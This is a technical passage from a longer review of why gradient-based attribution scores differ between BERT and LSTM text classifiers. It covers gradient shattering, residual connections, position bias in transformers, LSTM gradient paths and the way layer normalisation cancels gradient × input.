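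They explain the difference by counting paths, this time from unit to unit instead of from layer to layer. In a rectifier network, the gradient is a sum over paths, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active for the input. At initialisation the weights are independent with mean zero, so the products along two different paths are uncorrelated. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs then depends only on the co-active paths, those whose units are all active for both inputs.

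The theorems assume that half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, as if each unit tossed a fair coin for every input. Suppose there are *N* units per layer and each weight has variance 2/*N*, a standard choice for rectifiers. The variance of the gradient at one input, and the covariance between two inputs, are then

$$\left(\frac{N}{2}\right)^{L}\left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{L} = 1, \qquad \left(\frac{N}{4}\right)^{L}\left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

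The correlation between the two gradients therefore halves with every layer.

### Why skips alone are not enough

With a skip connection around each layer, the gradient variance doubles at every layer, because the skip and the branch each pass on the full variance. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs is multiplied by only 1 + ½, because the skip passes on all of it and the branch passes on half. After $L$ layers, the correlation is therefore $(3/4)^L$, which still decays exponentially but much more slowly than the $1/2^L$ without skips.

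Slow decay requires two more ingredients. One is batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a batch of inputs. The other is a factor β that multiplies each branch before the addition; practitioners had already found that values of 0.1 to 0.3 made training more stable. With both, Balduzzi and colleagues obtain a correlation of about $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. That formula holds only for deep networks. At *L* = 24 and β = 0.1 it gives 2, which is impossible for a correlation, so the 24-layer values below come from the exact expression in their appendix:

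$$\frac{\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2(l-1)+1}\right)}{\beta^2(L-1)+1}$$

| Network | Correlation between gradients | 24 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skips | $1/2^L$ | 0.00000006 | effectively 0 |
| Skips only | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.001 | effectively 0 |
| Skips, batch normalisation, β = 1 | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| Skips, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | about $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ for large *L* | 0.90 | 0.7 |

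The values of 0.1 and 0.7 come from Balduzzi and colleagues. At BERT's depth of 24 blocks, adding skip connections raises the correlation from almost zero to only 0.001, while also normalising and shrinking the branches raises it to between 0.23 and 0.90.

In every row, the layer multiplies the correlation by $1 - p/2$, where *p* is the branch's share of the variance after the addition. The factor is ½ without a skip (*p* = 1) and ¾ with a plain skip (*p* = ½). Under batch normalisation with β = 1, each branch adds one unit of variance to a growing total, so *p* is about 1/*l* at layer *l*, and deep layers hardly reduce the correlation. Balduzzi and colleagues also analyse a network whose layers mix skip and branch in fixed proportions. If *p* is 1/*L* in each of its *L* layers, the correlation approaches $1/\sqrt{e}$, or about 0.61, as the network gets deeper, but they point out that each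 layer then does almost nothing. Residual connections therefore keep gradients smooth to the extent that the branches are weak relative to the skip path.

Networks can also have smooth gradients without residual connections. Balduzzi and colleagues paired rectifiers and gave them mirrored weights, which made every layer exactly linear at the start of training. A linear network has the same gradient at every input, so its gradients cannot shatter. With this "looks linear" initialization, networks without skip connections trained about as well as residual networks at depths of up to 198 layers, while ordinary rectifier networks got steadily worse with depth.

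### What the theorems leave out

The theorems describe pairs of inputs as different as two typical data points, but noise in attribution usually means differences between close neighbours, such as the copies that SmoothGrad makes of one sentence. Close neighbours activate mostly the same units, and the counting argument extends to them. If a fraction *q* of the units active for one input are also active for the other, the correlation is $q^L$ without skips and $((1+q)/2)^L$ with plain skips. For *q* = 0.95 and 24 layers, the correlations are 0.29 and 0.54. Skips still help, but the contrast is much smaller than in the table.

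Balduzzi and colleagues found that, without batch normalisation, many units deep in a network without skips were active either for every input or for none. Units that are always active behave linearly and do not contribute to shattering. Batch normalisation makes most units active for about half the inputs, which uses the units better but scrambles the gradient in a network without skips. In a residual network, it keeps gradients structured by weakening the later branches. Transformers use layer normalisation, which works within one token's vector instead of across a batch, so their units are not guaranteed to be active for half the inputs.

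A more basic problem for the BERT hypothesis is that shattering need not affect the gradient norm. In the network without skips, the gradient has variance 1 at every depth, so its expected squared length stays the same while its direction becomes unpredictable. Shattering should therefore damage the gradient mean and gradient × input, which depend on direction, but not the norm. If BERT's residual connections protected the direction of its gradients, gradient × input should have benefited, yet on BERT it did far worse than the norm.

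The theorems also compare the same gradient component at two different inputs, whereas attribution compares different tokens within one input. They apply only at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training and called its effect on training an open problem. They found the same pattern outside their simplified model, using convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers and real images. They took the gradient with respect to the input for each image in a batch of 256 and measured how closely the set of gradients resembled random noise. The resemblance grew much faster with depth in networks without skip connections. Attribution methods use the same kind of gradient, but these networks were not transformers or recurrent networks.

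### Transformers at initialisation

Theory about transformers mostly concerns the size of gradients, because gradients that are too large or too small make training fail. Much of this theory is about where to put the normalisation. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares BERT's placement, after the residual addition (post-norm), with the newer placement inside the residual branch (pre-norm). It proves that at initialisation, expected gradients for the parameters near the output are large in the post-norm design, while pre-norm gradients are well behaved. This explains why post-norm models need a warm-up period with very small training steps. The paper's post-norm German–English translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about 34 with it.

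*Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) concludes that among post-norm models, only decoders, the half of a translation model that writes the output, have vanishing gradients at initialisation. Encoders, which read the input, do not, so the gradients of an untrained BERT, a post-norm encoder, should still reach its input. In pre-norm models, the gradient's variance is at least as large in lower layers as in higher ones, because each branch adds variance to the gradient that the skip connection passes back. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives formulas for the mean and variance of the gradient at every component of a transformer. However, the variance at one input measures the gradient's size, and Balduzzi and colleagues' results show that it can stay constant while the gradient shatters.

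In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated the strength of the attention branch relative to the vector it adds to, in models that generate text. In a pre-norm model, the vector keeps growing as branches add to it, so the relative strength of attention falls as 1/*l* at layer *l*. In a post-norm model, normalisation resets the vector's size after every block, so the relative strength stays the same at every depth. This result bears on gradient noise only by analogy. The pre-norm design resembles batch-normalised residual networks, where the correlation between gradients falls slowly. The post-norm design, which BERT uses, resembles plain skips, where the correlation falls exponentially.

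The theory offered in support of the hypothesis may therefore suit BERT less well than newer transformers. How much this matters depends on the strength of the branches. With 24 branches, the rule above would give a correlation of 0.001 if each supplied half the variance, 0.29 if each supplied a tenth, and 0.89 if each supplied a hundredth. In Wang and colleagues' networks, the feed-forward branch adds only about 1% to the variance at initialisation, so the correlation can decay exponentially and still fall only slightly over 24 blocks. However, the rule comes from rectifier networks, and attention has no units that switch on and off, so these figures are not predictions for BERT.

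Attention can also cause a failure that rectifier networks do not have. Each head averages over tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors more alike. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 proof by Yihe Dong, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas that in untrained transformers without skip connections, all the vectors converge to a single one extremely fast as layers are added. Layer normalisation and feed-forward blocks only slow this convergence, which is called rank collapse. Once the vectors have collapsed, they no longer contain the information needed to distinguish one token from another.

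Skips prevent complete collapse at any finite depth, but Noci and colleagues showed that the vectors still align within a few layers. Their formulas allow a worked example. Define the similarity of *n* tokens with vectors $x_i$ and mean vector $\bar{x}$ as

$$t = \frac{n\,\|\bar{x}\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}$$

This is 1 when all the vectors are identical and 1/*n* when they are of equal length and at right angles to one another. With plain skips, and leaving out layer normalisation, the expected similarity after *L* transformer layers is approximately

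$$t_L = \frac{2^L\,t_0}{(2^L-1)\,t_0 + 1}$$

In a text of 200 unrelated tokens, token similarity starts at 0.005 and reaches 0.95 after 12 layers. If the network multiplies each branch by $1/\sqrt{L}$, the similarity rises only to 0.013. As with gradient shattering, skip connections give limited protection unless the branches' outputs are small.

Noci and colleagues assume that attention is uniform at initialisation, so every token gives equal weight to every other. Xiong and colleagues use a similar simplification. This is reasonable for studying the start of training, but it rules out any conclusion about localisation. If a classifier reads its answer from one position, as BERT's does, and has uniform attention and linear blocks, as in Noci and colleagues' formulas, swapping two tokens at other positions doesn't change its output. Every token except the one at the position it reads therefore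 has exactly the same gradient, with or without residual connections. Differences between these tokens appear only once training has made attention selective or the nonlinear parts of the network respond differently to different tokens.

### Trained networks

Wang and colleagues followed gradients into training, in 48-layer models with 180 million parameters. They used a simpler relative of layer normalisation, RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size without subtracting the mean. If $N_l$ is the Jacobian of the normalisation, the factor that each block contributes to the gradient is

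$$\text{pre-norm: } I + J_l N_l \qquad\qquad \text{post-norm: } N_l\,(I + J_l)$$

With post-norm, $N_l$ multiplies the skip as well as the branch, and it shrinks the gradient when the vector being normalised is large. A post-norm model trained stably at a learning rate of 0.0006. At 0.0008 it collapsed around step 2,644, and gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude within about ten steps.

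The collapse does little to determine which tokens get the highest scores. Token vectors in a collapsed network are nearly identical, so normalisation shrinks all their gradients by about the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The collapse also doesn't occur in BERT classifiers that work well.

Trained transformers may not use their skips as the path expansion suggests. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*, by Erwan Fagnou and three colleagues, describes a way to speed up training by computing only the paths that go through at most *k* branches. On a 110-layer image classifier with 54 skips, paths through at most 4 branches were enough to match ordinary training, which fits Veit and colleagues' findings. On a small 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer, the same method diverged. Fagnou and colleagues believe the blocks had learned to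 cancel part of their residual connection.

They fixed the method by counting a fifth of each skip as part of the branch. If each block really cancelled a fifth of the skip, the path that avoids every branch would carry $0.8^{24}$, or about 0.5%, of the gradient. For RoBERTa, a share of four fifths worked well. They chose both values with little tuning, so neither measures how much the blocks cancel. They also found that, in all the models they analysed, the part of the gradient that uses only skips became a worse approximation to the full gradient as training went on. However, they took gradients with respect to the weights, not the input as attribution does.

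Moving part of the skip into the branch does not change the exact gradient, because the function stays the same. Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, moved the whole skip into the branch. They used simplified residual networks in which each skip bypasses a single layer and there is no batch normalisation. Such a network is identical to one without skips in which certain weights are larger by 1. If the two start from matching weights and the penalty on large weights is adjusted to match, they remain identical throughout training. Residual connections therefore affect the gradients of these networks only through the starting weights and the solution that training reaches. The noise in the paper's title is added to the weights, so the measurements do not test whether gradients are smooth across inputs.

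Testing the premise therefore requires comparing networks trained with and without skips that perform equally well, although these will probably have learned different solutions. Deleting the skips from a trained BERT would break it, and the broken network's gradients would explain nothing about the original. None of the studies above made that comparison for attribution. They measured gradient size, correlations, training speed or accuracy, and did not check attribution scores against tokens known to decide the output. Nor did any of them measure how much a trained language model's input gradients fluctuate between neighbouring inputs. This fluctuation may be considerable even with residual connections, given SmoothGrad's large gains on some transformers.

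The "looks linear" initialization is a useful third case for such a test because it gives a deep network without skip connections smooth gradients, at least at the start of training. If planted tokens got accurate scores in that network and in a residual network, but not in an ordinary network without skips, smoothness would be the likely cause. If the scores were accurate only in the residual network, the cause would have to be something else about residual connections.

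## How gradients reach earlier tokens in recurrent networks and transformers

Shattering, as Balduzzi and colleagues describe it, makes a gradient's direction unpredictable across many layers but can leave its length unchanged. In a recurrent network, the gradient may instead stay smooth but shrink with every time step it travels back, so that early tokens get low scores. This is the vanishing saliency that Ismail and colleagues describe. Unlike a saturated output, it can change the ranking of tokens, because the gradient shrinks more for earlier tokens.

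### Two routes back through an LSTM

An LSTM's gradient for the input at step *t* contains one Jacobian for each later step. The state has two parts, the cell state and the hidden state, so each of these Jacobians has four blocks:

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}} = \begin{pmatrix} F_t & \Psi_t \\ D_tF_t & D_t\Psi_t + O_t \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $F_t$ and $D_t$ are diagonal matrices. $F_t$ contains the forget gate $f_t$, and $D_t$ contains $o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_t))$, the derivative of the hidden state with respect to the cell state. $\Psi_t$ is the effect of the previous hidden state on the new cell state through the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate content. $O_t$ is its effect on the new hidden state through the output gate. $\Psi_t$ and $O_t$ are both linear in the recurrent weights.

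Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *h-detach*, separate the contributions of the previous cell state (the left column) from those of the previous hidden state (the right column). They studied the gradients that train the weights, but gradients for the inputs pass through the same Jacobians. Multiplying the Jacobians out gives a sum over paths, much like the sum for a residual network. One path stays in the cell state until the last step *T*:

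$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T}\; D_T\; F_T\,F_{T-1}\cdots F_{t+1}\;\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The forget gates are the only factors on this path that compound with distance. If a component's gate stays at 0.9, 0.5% of the gradient remains after 50 steps, compared with 61% if it stays at 0.99. Over the 200 tokens of a typical IMDB review, gates of 0.99 leave 13% and gates of 0.999 leave 82%.

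The LSTM's cell state gives gradients an additive path through time, so the LSTM differs less from BERT than the residual-connection hypothesis assumes. A residual layer multiplies the gradient by $I + J_l$, and an LSTM step multiplies the gradient of the cell state by $F_t$ plus other terms, so the path acts as a gated skip connection. The main difference is that a transformer's skip connection always has weight 1 before normalisation, while the LSTM's has learned gates that can close.

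Ismail and colleagues derive a much faster decay. They track only the hidden state between steps and assume that every term containing a recurrent weight matrix eventually vanishes, leaving a factor of $o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$ per step. In the exact derivation, the first two parts of this factor appear only once on the cell-state path, in $D_T$, because the cell state passes from one step to the next without going through the output gate or the tanh. An LSTM's gradients can therefore vanish over time, but the architecture doesn't make this inevitable. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a tanh value of 0.5, the simplified formula leaves about $3 \times 10^{-22}$ of the gradient after 50 steps, while the exact path leaves 0.23.

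The paths through the hidden state contain products of recurrent weight matrices. They die out if the weights are small and can grow very large if the weights are large, in which case they swamp the cell-state path. Kanuparthi and colleagues argued that this is harmful because the cell-state path carries the long-range information. To test this, they randomly blocked gradients on one route or the other during training:

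- **Blocking the cell state.** The LSTM failed to learn within 500 epochs to copy ten symbols after a delay of 100 steps, which an ordinary LSTM usually learned in about 150. On images of digits read one pixel at a time, no run got above 60% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for an ordinary LSTM.
- **Blocking the hidden state.** This helped. With a delay of 300 steps, the best ordinary run reached about 82% on the copying task, while runs with some blocking reached about 100%.

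The digit images have 784 pixels, so the ordinary LSTM's 98.5% accuracy shows that useful gradients can cross hundreds of steps. The experiments also suggest that distance in time could make an early token's gradient noisy rather than small. The gradient might be large but consist mostly of hidden-state terms that carry little information about the token's long-range effect. This is a guess, since Kanuparthi and colleagues did not examine input gradients.

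Vanishing saliency is a poor explanation for the planted-token results in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. If a gradient shrinks a hundredfold as it propagates back but keeps its direction, its dot product with the token's embedding also shrinks a hundredfold. The gradient norm and gradient × input should then both miss early tokens. Yet on the LSTM, gradient × input found single planted tokens essentially every time, even though their positions were random.

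### The box experiments

Ismail and colleagues tested LSTMs on artificial data where they knew which inputs mattered. Each example was a grid of Gaussian noise with 100 time steps and 100 features per step. They added 1 to every value in a box within the grid for positive examples and subtracted 1 for negative ones. The box covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30, and values outside it carried no information about the label. They used the absolute value of each input's gradient as its attribution score.

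They graded the resulting map *R* with weighted Jaccard similarity, which compares it with the absolute values of the input:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|,\,R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|,\,R_i)}$$

The table gives this similarity, with the network's accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) |
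| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with mean pooling | 0.007 (99.9%) | 0.038 (100%) | 0.033 (99.9%) |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The plain LSTM was only 53.4% accurate on the early-box dataset, where guessing would give 50%. It had learned almost nothing about the box, so a map would have little to show, and the result is not clear evidence of vanishing saliency. The same problem affects three other datasets, in which the box moved between examples or was split into three, because the plain LSTM was only 49 to 52% accurate on them.

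The middle box is much better evidence because the LSTM was 98.6% accurate there, which is possible only if it used the box, and its similarity was still 0.000. The box ended about 30 steps before the output. In an example map from this dataset, the only visible scores are in the last few steps, which contain pure noise.

The similarity values are hard to interpret because the formula compares the map with the whole input, including noise, rather than with the box. A perfect map, with 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere, would score only about 0.23 for a 30-step box that covered all 100 features, and less for a narrower one. The 0.10 to 0.12 for input-cell attention is therefore better than it looks. The formula also depends on scale, so a map that ranked every value correctly would score close to zero if all its gradients were tiny. The second measure that Ismail and colleagues used, a distance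 between the map and the box, also depends on scale. A blank map would score exactly 1 on it, and the plain LSTM scored 1.003 on the middle box. Unless the researchers rescaled the maps first, the LSTM's failure may be partly due to small gradients everywhere.

The pooling results also suggest that distance alone does not explain low similarity. Pooling takes the maximum or the mean of the hidden states over all steps, which gives every step a short route to the output. With max pooling, the LSTM was almost perfectly accurate on all three boxes, but its similarity never exceeded 0.002. On the late box, the plain LSTM had higher similarity. One possible reason for the low similarity with max pooling is that the classifier's output saturated.

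Self-attention, here a learned weighting of the hidden states at all steps, removed the bias towards late steps. Similarity was almost the same for all three boxes. The LSTM in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* also had an attention classifier, so it probably had little of this bias.

Changing how an LSTM is trained can also remove the bias. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the box experiment with two LSTMs of the same design. The LSTM trained in the ordinary way detected the box better the later it appeared, while the LSTM trained with a procedure meant to produce cleaner gradients detected it at any position. So the bias depends on what an LSTM learns as well as on its architecture.

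### Input-cell attention

Ismail and colleagues' remedy, input-cell attention, changes what the LSTM reads at each step. Instead of the current input alone, the cell receives weighted averages of all inputs so far. If $X_t$ is the matrix of inputs up to step *t*, the cell's new input is

$$M_t = A_tX_t, \qquad A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^{\top})\big)$$

Each row of $A_t$ contains one positive weight per input, and the weights in a row sum to 1. For the experiments, Ismail and colleagues averaged the rows of $M_t$ into a single vector $m_t$, which takes the place of $x_t$ in the LSTM equations. The gradient for the input at step *k* then becomes a sum over all the steps that read it:

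$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_k} = \sum_{t=k}^{T}\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_T}\,\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\;\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial m_t}\,\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial x_k}$$

The term for *t* = *T* contains no step Jacobians. The first input can therefore reach the output as directly as the last one, scaled by its attention weight rather than by a long product of gates.

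The maps also improved when Ismail and colleagues fed the network images of the digits 1, 6 and 7 one row at a time, for 28 steps. The plain LSTM's scores faded for the upper rows, while input-cell attention recovered those scores.

Some of the results fit the direct-path explanation less neatly, since a direct path makes a large gradient possible but doesn't guarantee that it falls in the right place. When only the last 10 steps used input-cell attention, the scores reached further back than in a plain LSTM but still faded out, even though the last step alone should provide a direct path to every input. Perhaps the network gave early inputs little weight. Adding input-cell attention to the mean-pooling LSTM lowered its similarity on late boxes from 0.033 to 0.003. On the dataset with moving boxes, the LSTM with input-cell attention had a higher similarity than the one with self-attention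 (0.104 against 0.060) but was much less accurate (77.6% against 100%).

### Attention paths in a transformer

A transformer has direct paths between positions by design. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, gives the Jacobian of an attention block with one head and a residual connection. Leaving out normalisation, it is

$$\frac{\partial x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}}{\partial x_j^{l-1}} = \delta_{ij}\,I + a_{ij}\,W_{OV} + S_{ij}$$

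where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if *i* and *j* are the same position and 0 otherwise. The first term is the residual connection. The second is the content that position *i* takes from position *j*, in proportion to the attention weight. The third, $S_{ij}$, is the effect of token *j* on the attention weights themselves.

Without the feed-forward blocks, which work on each position separately, the gradient from position *n* in the last layer to token *j* is a sum over all sequences of positions that lead from *j* to *n*:

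$$\frac{\partial x_n^{L}}{\partial x_j^{0}} = \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\delta_{k_lk_{l-1}}I + a^{l}_{k_lk_{l-1}}W^{l}_{OV} + S^{l}_{k_lk_{l-1}}\Big), \qquad k_0=j,\;\; k_L=n$$

The order of the matrices depends on whether one writes vectors as rows or columns.

In a transformer, a gradient path can follow the residual connection at position *j* for several layers, move to position *n* in a single attention step, and follow the residual connection there to the output. This path contains one attention weight, whether the tokens are 2 or 200 positions apart. If position *n* attends equally to 200 tokens, that weight is 0.5%, about the fraction of the gradient that remains in an LSTM after 50 steps with forget gates of 0.9. But equal attention reduces every token's gradient by the same factor and so preserves their ranking, whereas the LSTM's forget gates shrink the gradient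 further with each step back.

These single-jump paths exist because of the residual connections. Without them, every path would go through attention in every layer and be multiplied by a small attention weight each time. So residual connections clearly help gradients get from one position to another, apart from any effect they have on noise.

### Over-squashing and position bias

Sensitivity to some tokens can still be lost in a transformer. One reason is over-squashing, a term from graph neural networks, which pass information between the connected nodes of a graph. If a node has to take in information from a rapidly growing number of other nodes, its fixed-size vector cannot hold all of it, and the gradient with respect to distant nodes shrinks. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, applied the idea to transformers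 that generate text. These have a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones, and they predict the next word from the last position. Barbero and colleagues proved that

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_j}\right\| \;\le\; C\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{a^{l}_{k_lk_{l-1}}}{\beta_l} + \delta_{k_lk_{l-1}}\right)$$

where $y_n$ is the final vector at the last position and *C* and $\beta_l$ are constants, the latter standing for normalisation. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed, which removes the *S* terms. It is also only an upper bound: a token with a low bound must have a small gradient, but a token with a high bound need not have a large one.

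The causal mask gives early tokens more paths to the last position. With five tokens and three layers, 15 paths lead there from the first token and only one from the last token. BERT has no causal mask, so every token has 25 paths to the last position, and path counts give no reason to expect a preference for early or late tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that causal masking biases attention towards earlier positions as depth increases, and that position encodings that favour nearby tokens partly offset this.

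Chowdhury calculated the bias exactly for untrained networks, where each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Let $\alpha$ be the relative weight of attention and $1-\alpha$ that of the residual connection in each of *H* layers. Paths with exactly *r* attention steps then have a combined weight of $p_r = \binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}$, and the influence of an earlier token on the last position is

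$$\rho(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{H} p_r\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

The remaining weight, $p_0 = (1-\alpha)^H$, belongs to the path that uses only residual connections, and all of it goes to the last token. The total influence is 1, so a value of 1 at any *x* means an equal share. The resulting curve is U-shaped, high at the start and at the very end.

Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a dead zone of order $1/(H-1)!$, but that holds only without residual connections. For $\alpha = 1$ and 24 layers, the value halfway through the text is below $10^{-26}$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the same formula gives 0.46 of an equal share there, because paths with one or two attention steps still contribute. The value 1% into the text is 7.4, and the last token has 8% of all influence. In a text of 2,048 tokens, that is about 350 times the influence of a token in the middle.

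Measurements on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, are closer to the second calculation. Chowdhury measured the size of the Jacobian of the last position's final vector with respect to each input. The largest value was about 100 times the smallest before training, and about 1,000 times the smallest in the pretrained model. Before training, the curve of these values across positions was practically the same with and without position encodings. This is evidence against Barbero and colleagues' suggestion that models learn their preference for recent tokens in training, although training may well strengthen it. The pretrained model's curve also had sharp spikes, whose positions depended on the content. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents, the spikes appeared at the joins.

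A gradient norm in such a model therefore reflects a token's position as well as its content. Larger models also show this effect. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient norm of the predicted next word's probability at every position in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens, the norms formed broad, often U-shaped curves across positions.

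They also changed the strength of the residual connections relative to attention in six trained models. Multiplying the output of every attention block by 0.8, which makes the residual connections relatively stronger, moved 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points of the total gradient norm to the last 26 tokens. The first 26 tokens lost 0.5 to 1.2 points. The shifts were in the predicted direction in all six models, though some were too small to distinguish from zero. This is rare experimental evidence that residual connections shift gradient scores towards recent tokens in trained language models, but the experiment did not measure noise.

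### Whether a small gradient is an error

A small gradient for an early token always means that the output has low sensitivity to that token. Whether it also means that the token didn't matter depends on why the gradient is small.

Sometimes the network really does ignore the token, as the plain LSTM did with the early boxes, or cannot respond to it. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, a Google language model, for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero. When the string reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did much better when asked for the first digit of a string that began with a zero. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the difference between a transformer's final vectors for a sequence and for the same sequence with its last token repeated approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. In Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model, the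 difference approached the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) links this collapse to over-squashing and notes that it affects the last token disproportionately. If the network cannot distinguish a token's presence from its absence, a near-zero gradient would be the correct score for that token. Separating the digits with commas kept the vectors apart, so the collapse depends on the input as well as the architecture.

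Removing tokens gives an independent check of the gradient results. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced one embedding at a time with zeros and recorded the change in the predicted word's logit. The average profile over positions was close to the gradient profile. Turning one profile into the other would require moving influence by an average of 6% of the text's length, or about 15 tokens out of 256. The low gradients in the middle of a text therefore mostly reflect low influence. But these are averages over 1,000 texts, so the two methods could still disagree about which token mattered in a particular sentence.

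The LSTM's gradients did poorly on the same kind of check in a test on brain scans. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to recognise which task a person was performing from a recording of the task followed by a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the features in the plain LSTM's top-scoring 10% came from the rest period, and removing that top 10% lowered its accuracy by only 2%. Removing the features that scored highest in the LSTM with input-cell attention lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the plain LSTM relied more on those features than on the ones its own gradients ranked highest.

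Its gradients could still have measured sensitivity correctly. The last inputs act on the state just before the output, so small changes to them can have a large effect even if their values contribute little. An early token can instead contribute a lot but have almost no gradient. Suppose it sets a memory cell to 5 and the forget gate then stays fully open. The cell's contribution to the hidden state is proportional to tanh(5), or about 0.9999, and deleting the token would remove it. But the slope of the tanh there is only about 0.0002, so the token's gradient through the cell is almost zero, even though nothing has decayed over time. The LSTM's accurate but nearly blank maps for the middle box could have arisen in this way, through gradients vanishing over time, or through both. Measuring the forget gates would help distinguish these causes.

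## How layer normalisation and gates distort gradient scores

The contrast between BERT and the LSTM could arise even if every gradient were smooth, without the noise that spoils the LSTM's scores under the residual-connection hypothesis. BERT's normalisation step cancels gradient × input, while an LSTM's gates can flatten the gradient at the tokens that matter most, which hurts the gradient norm more than it hurts gradient × input.

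### What BERT's first normalisation cancels

BERT makes a token's embedding by adding a learned vector for the word, one for its position, and one for the input segment it belongs to. It then applies layer normalisation to the sum *e* before the first block, so the output depends on *e* only through LN(*e*). The derivation below omits the tiny constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

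Adding the same number to every component of *e* doesn't change LN(*e*), so it doesn't change the output either. The output's rate of change under this shift is the sum of the gradient's components, so that sum, and therefore their mean, is zero for every token.

Multiplying *e* by a positive constant also leaves the output unchanged, so the output's rate of change in the direction of *e* is zero. That rate is the dot product of the gradient with *e*, which is the gradient × input score. Every token therefore scores zero, however much it matters.

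Integrated gradients from a zero baseline use the gradients at scaled-down embeddings $\alpha e$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The output is the same at all of these points except zero itself, but the gradients are longer near zero, because a step of fixed size changes the direction of a short vector more:

$$g_i(\alpha e) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,g_i(e)$$

Every token's gradient grows by the same factor, so the average over the path is the ordinary gradient times a constant, about 5.2 for 100 evenly spaced points and 7.5 for 1,000. Integrated gradients then rank the tokens exactly as gradient × input does. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, but these scores don't, because the whole change happens very close to zero, where the stabilising constant matters, and evenly spaced points miss it.

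As an example, let *e* = (1, 2, 6) and let the output be the first component after normalisation. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2.16, so the normalised vector is (−0.926, −0.463, 1.389). The gradient of the output with respect to *e* is about

$$g = (0.176,\; -0.220,\; 0.044)$$

The gradient's components add up to zero, and its dot product with *e* is also zero (0.176 − 0.441 + 0.265). Its L2 norm is 0.286, so only the norm shows that the output responds to this token.

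### How the published BERT scores compare

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* does not give this derivation, but several of its results fit it. On BERT, zero-baseline integrated gradients and gradient × input had identical precision for both logits and probabilities. On the LSTM, which has no such normalisation, the two methods differed, for example 0.67 against 0.35 on the IMDB token-in-context shortcut. Switching from logits to probabilities also lowered the precision of zero-baseline integrated gradients on the LSTM from 0.99 to 0.78 for single tokens in IMDB. The switch changed nothing on BERT, as one would expect if the output stays constant along the path.

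Switching between logits and probabilities only rescales the gradients, so it should never change the order of the tokens. But on BERT, the gradient mean's precision changed slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on IMDB token-in-context and from 0.41 to 0.44 on single-token Toxicity. This could happen if the true means were zero and the program was ranking rounding errors. Precision did not change for the gradient norm on BERT or for the gradient mean on the LSTM.

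The gradient × input scores on BERT do not behave like rounding errors, because their precision was the same for logits and probabilities. The program may therefore have multiplied the gradient by something other than the full sum *e*. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* mentions only the "input word embedding". If that means the word vector *w* alone, and *q* is the sum of the position and segment vectors, the score is

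$$g \cdot w = -\,g \cdot q \qquad\text{because}\qquad g\cdot(w+q) = 0$$

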